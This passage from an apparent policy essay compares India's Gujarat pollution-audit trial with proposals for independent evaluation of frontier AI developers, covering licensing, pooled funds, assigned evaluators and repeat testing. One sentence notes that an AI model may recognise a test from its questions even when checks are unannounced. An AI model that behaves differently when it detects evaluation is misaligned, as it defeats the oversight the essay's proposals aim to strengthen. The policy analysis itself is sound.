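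Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose imposing one official rating method because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, give companies a target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. They find that the conflicting scores still contain useful information. Berg (2025) favours standard disclosures by companies and more freedom for those who interpret them. For AI, this would mean requiring every developer to report the exact model version, the number of attempts and the prompts in the same format, while evaluators could still disagree about what the results mean.

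### How far the findings apply to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. Suppose a trial put six developers under the old rules and six under new ones, and the only two that misreported were under the old rules. Even if the rules made no difference, both would land in that group 23% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the new rules worked. A small market also makes evaluators more dependent on each client. An auditor who offended one plant in Gujarat had many other possible clients, but an AI evaluator who offends OpenAI or Anthropic may lose a large share of theirs. Having an outsider assign evaluators reduces their need to please a client, but they may still hope for a job at the company later.

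An AI system can change substantially between an evaluation and a second check. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. But evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and randomly reassigning them every few months would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for industries where auditors need such time to learn.

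**AI safety has no agreed unit of harm.** Gujarat had a known limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the accuracy bonus depended on two readings of the same quantity. A regulator could pay a similar bonus for reproducible test scores, but not easily for a judgement such as Anthropic's that Mythos 5.1 was not a substitute for its researchers. If the bonus depended on agreement with a second evaluator, the first would have a reason to guess the second's opinion instead of giving an honest one. Berg makes a related point about sustainability ratings, which unlike credit ratings have no single measurable outcome that could eventually settle a dispute.

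More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat trial than it needed. By contrast, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply of qualified AI evaluators as small and closely connected to the developers' own staff. If only one group can run a difficult biology test, the developer will know who is coming even if evaluators are assigned at random. Better pay might attract new evaluators, but training them will take time.

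A second evaluator can repeat a test on a public model if the developer keeps the exact version available, but can't easily repeat an interview or a six-day visit to investigate an incident. Unannounced checks are also less useful for AI models than they were for plants in Gujarat. Those plants knew the dates of their audits and could run more cleanly on those days, so unannounced visits were an improvement. An AI model may recognise a test from the questions, even if the evaluator comes unannounced.

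Several of these differences make a lenient report harder to detect, which strengthens the case for separating evaluators from developers but makes the Gujarat remedy harder to copy. None of them is a reason to think the old Gujarat system would be safer for AI.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Most current proposals start by licensing verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues list the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. Connecticut has set up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and California's SB 813 will also designate verifiers. Licences can exclude incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, and 29% of their readings under the old rules were false reports of compliance. A licensed verifier that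 depends on its client for the next contract has the same incentive to report compliance falsely.

Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, would go much further. Legislators would make companies pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the expected work and the company's size. One body would license evaluators. A separately governed administrator would run the fund, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it in stages. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults.

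This would reproduce two of the three changes in Gujarat, outside assignment and payment from a central pool. The main precedents are less complete. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but that money funds the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, but the agency reviews trials that the companies themselves ran. Both cases show that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that it can take over the choice of evaluator. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited company hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

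Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers a closer model. It can order a financial firm to pay for an expert review and can appoint the reviewer itself. A voluntary trust would be easier to start. Meta put $130 million into one to fund the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. But that board depends on Meta to add money to the trust, so an AI company with a similar arrangement could punish its evaluators by letting the fund run down.

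The Gujarat trial suggests some changes to the fund, starting with price. The central pool paid nearly twice the market rate, because the market rate didn't cover honest work. Duflo and colleagues estimated the new system's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures were far from definitive. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI. A fund that chose the cheapest acceptable bid might get poor evaluations, so Kalkar and colleagues sensibly compare costs only among bids that are good enough on expertise and security.

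Their method of selection leaves the administrator more discretion than a lottery would. In Gujarat, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor audit firms can influence the choice. Where several bidders are qualified for specialised AI work, the administrator could draw one at random, which would also protect it from accusations of favouritism. Drawing from everyone with a licence would be reckless for such work.

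Repeat testing needs the biggest change. The fund would keep a protected reserve for it, but would release the money only when documented risks or problems with the evidence justified it. An evaluator whose report showed no obvious problems would have little reason to expect a second test. The licensing body would also review some randomly chosen evaluations, which should catch missing evidence but may not catch a plausible false result. In Gujarat, every auditor knew that 20% of readings would be repeated. Repeating randomly chosen AI tests would be fairly cheap where the evaluator can save the model version and the test. A government short of money is most likely to drop this part of the system.

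The proposed fund would eventually also cover businesses that use AI, such as a company selling a tutoring program to schools. Kalkar and colleagues make a fair case that everyday harms deserve evaluation as much as catastrophic ones. But covering both from the start would spread a small number of evaluators thinly, and many of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet.

Funding also can't guarantee an evaluator access to a company's models. Transluce already works at OpenAI without a fee, yet OpenAI decides which models it sees. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on access and let an evaluator publish a formal finding of "insufficient evidence" when a company withheld something important. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, which matters if they trust silence as much as the players in the Harvard experiment did. Enforcement would still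 be difficult. Plants in Gujarat risked closure for failing to submit an audit, yet each year about three in ten of those in the trial submitted none.
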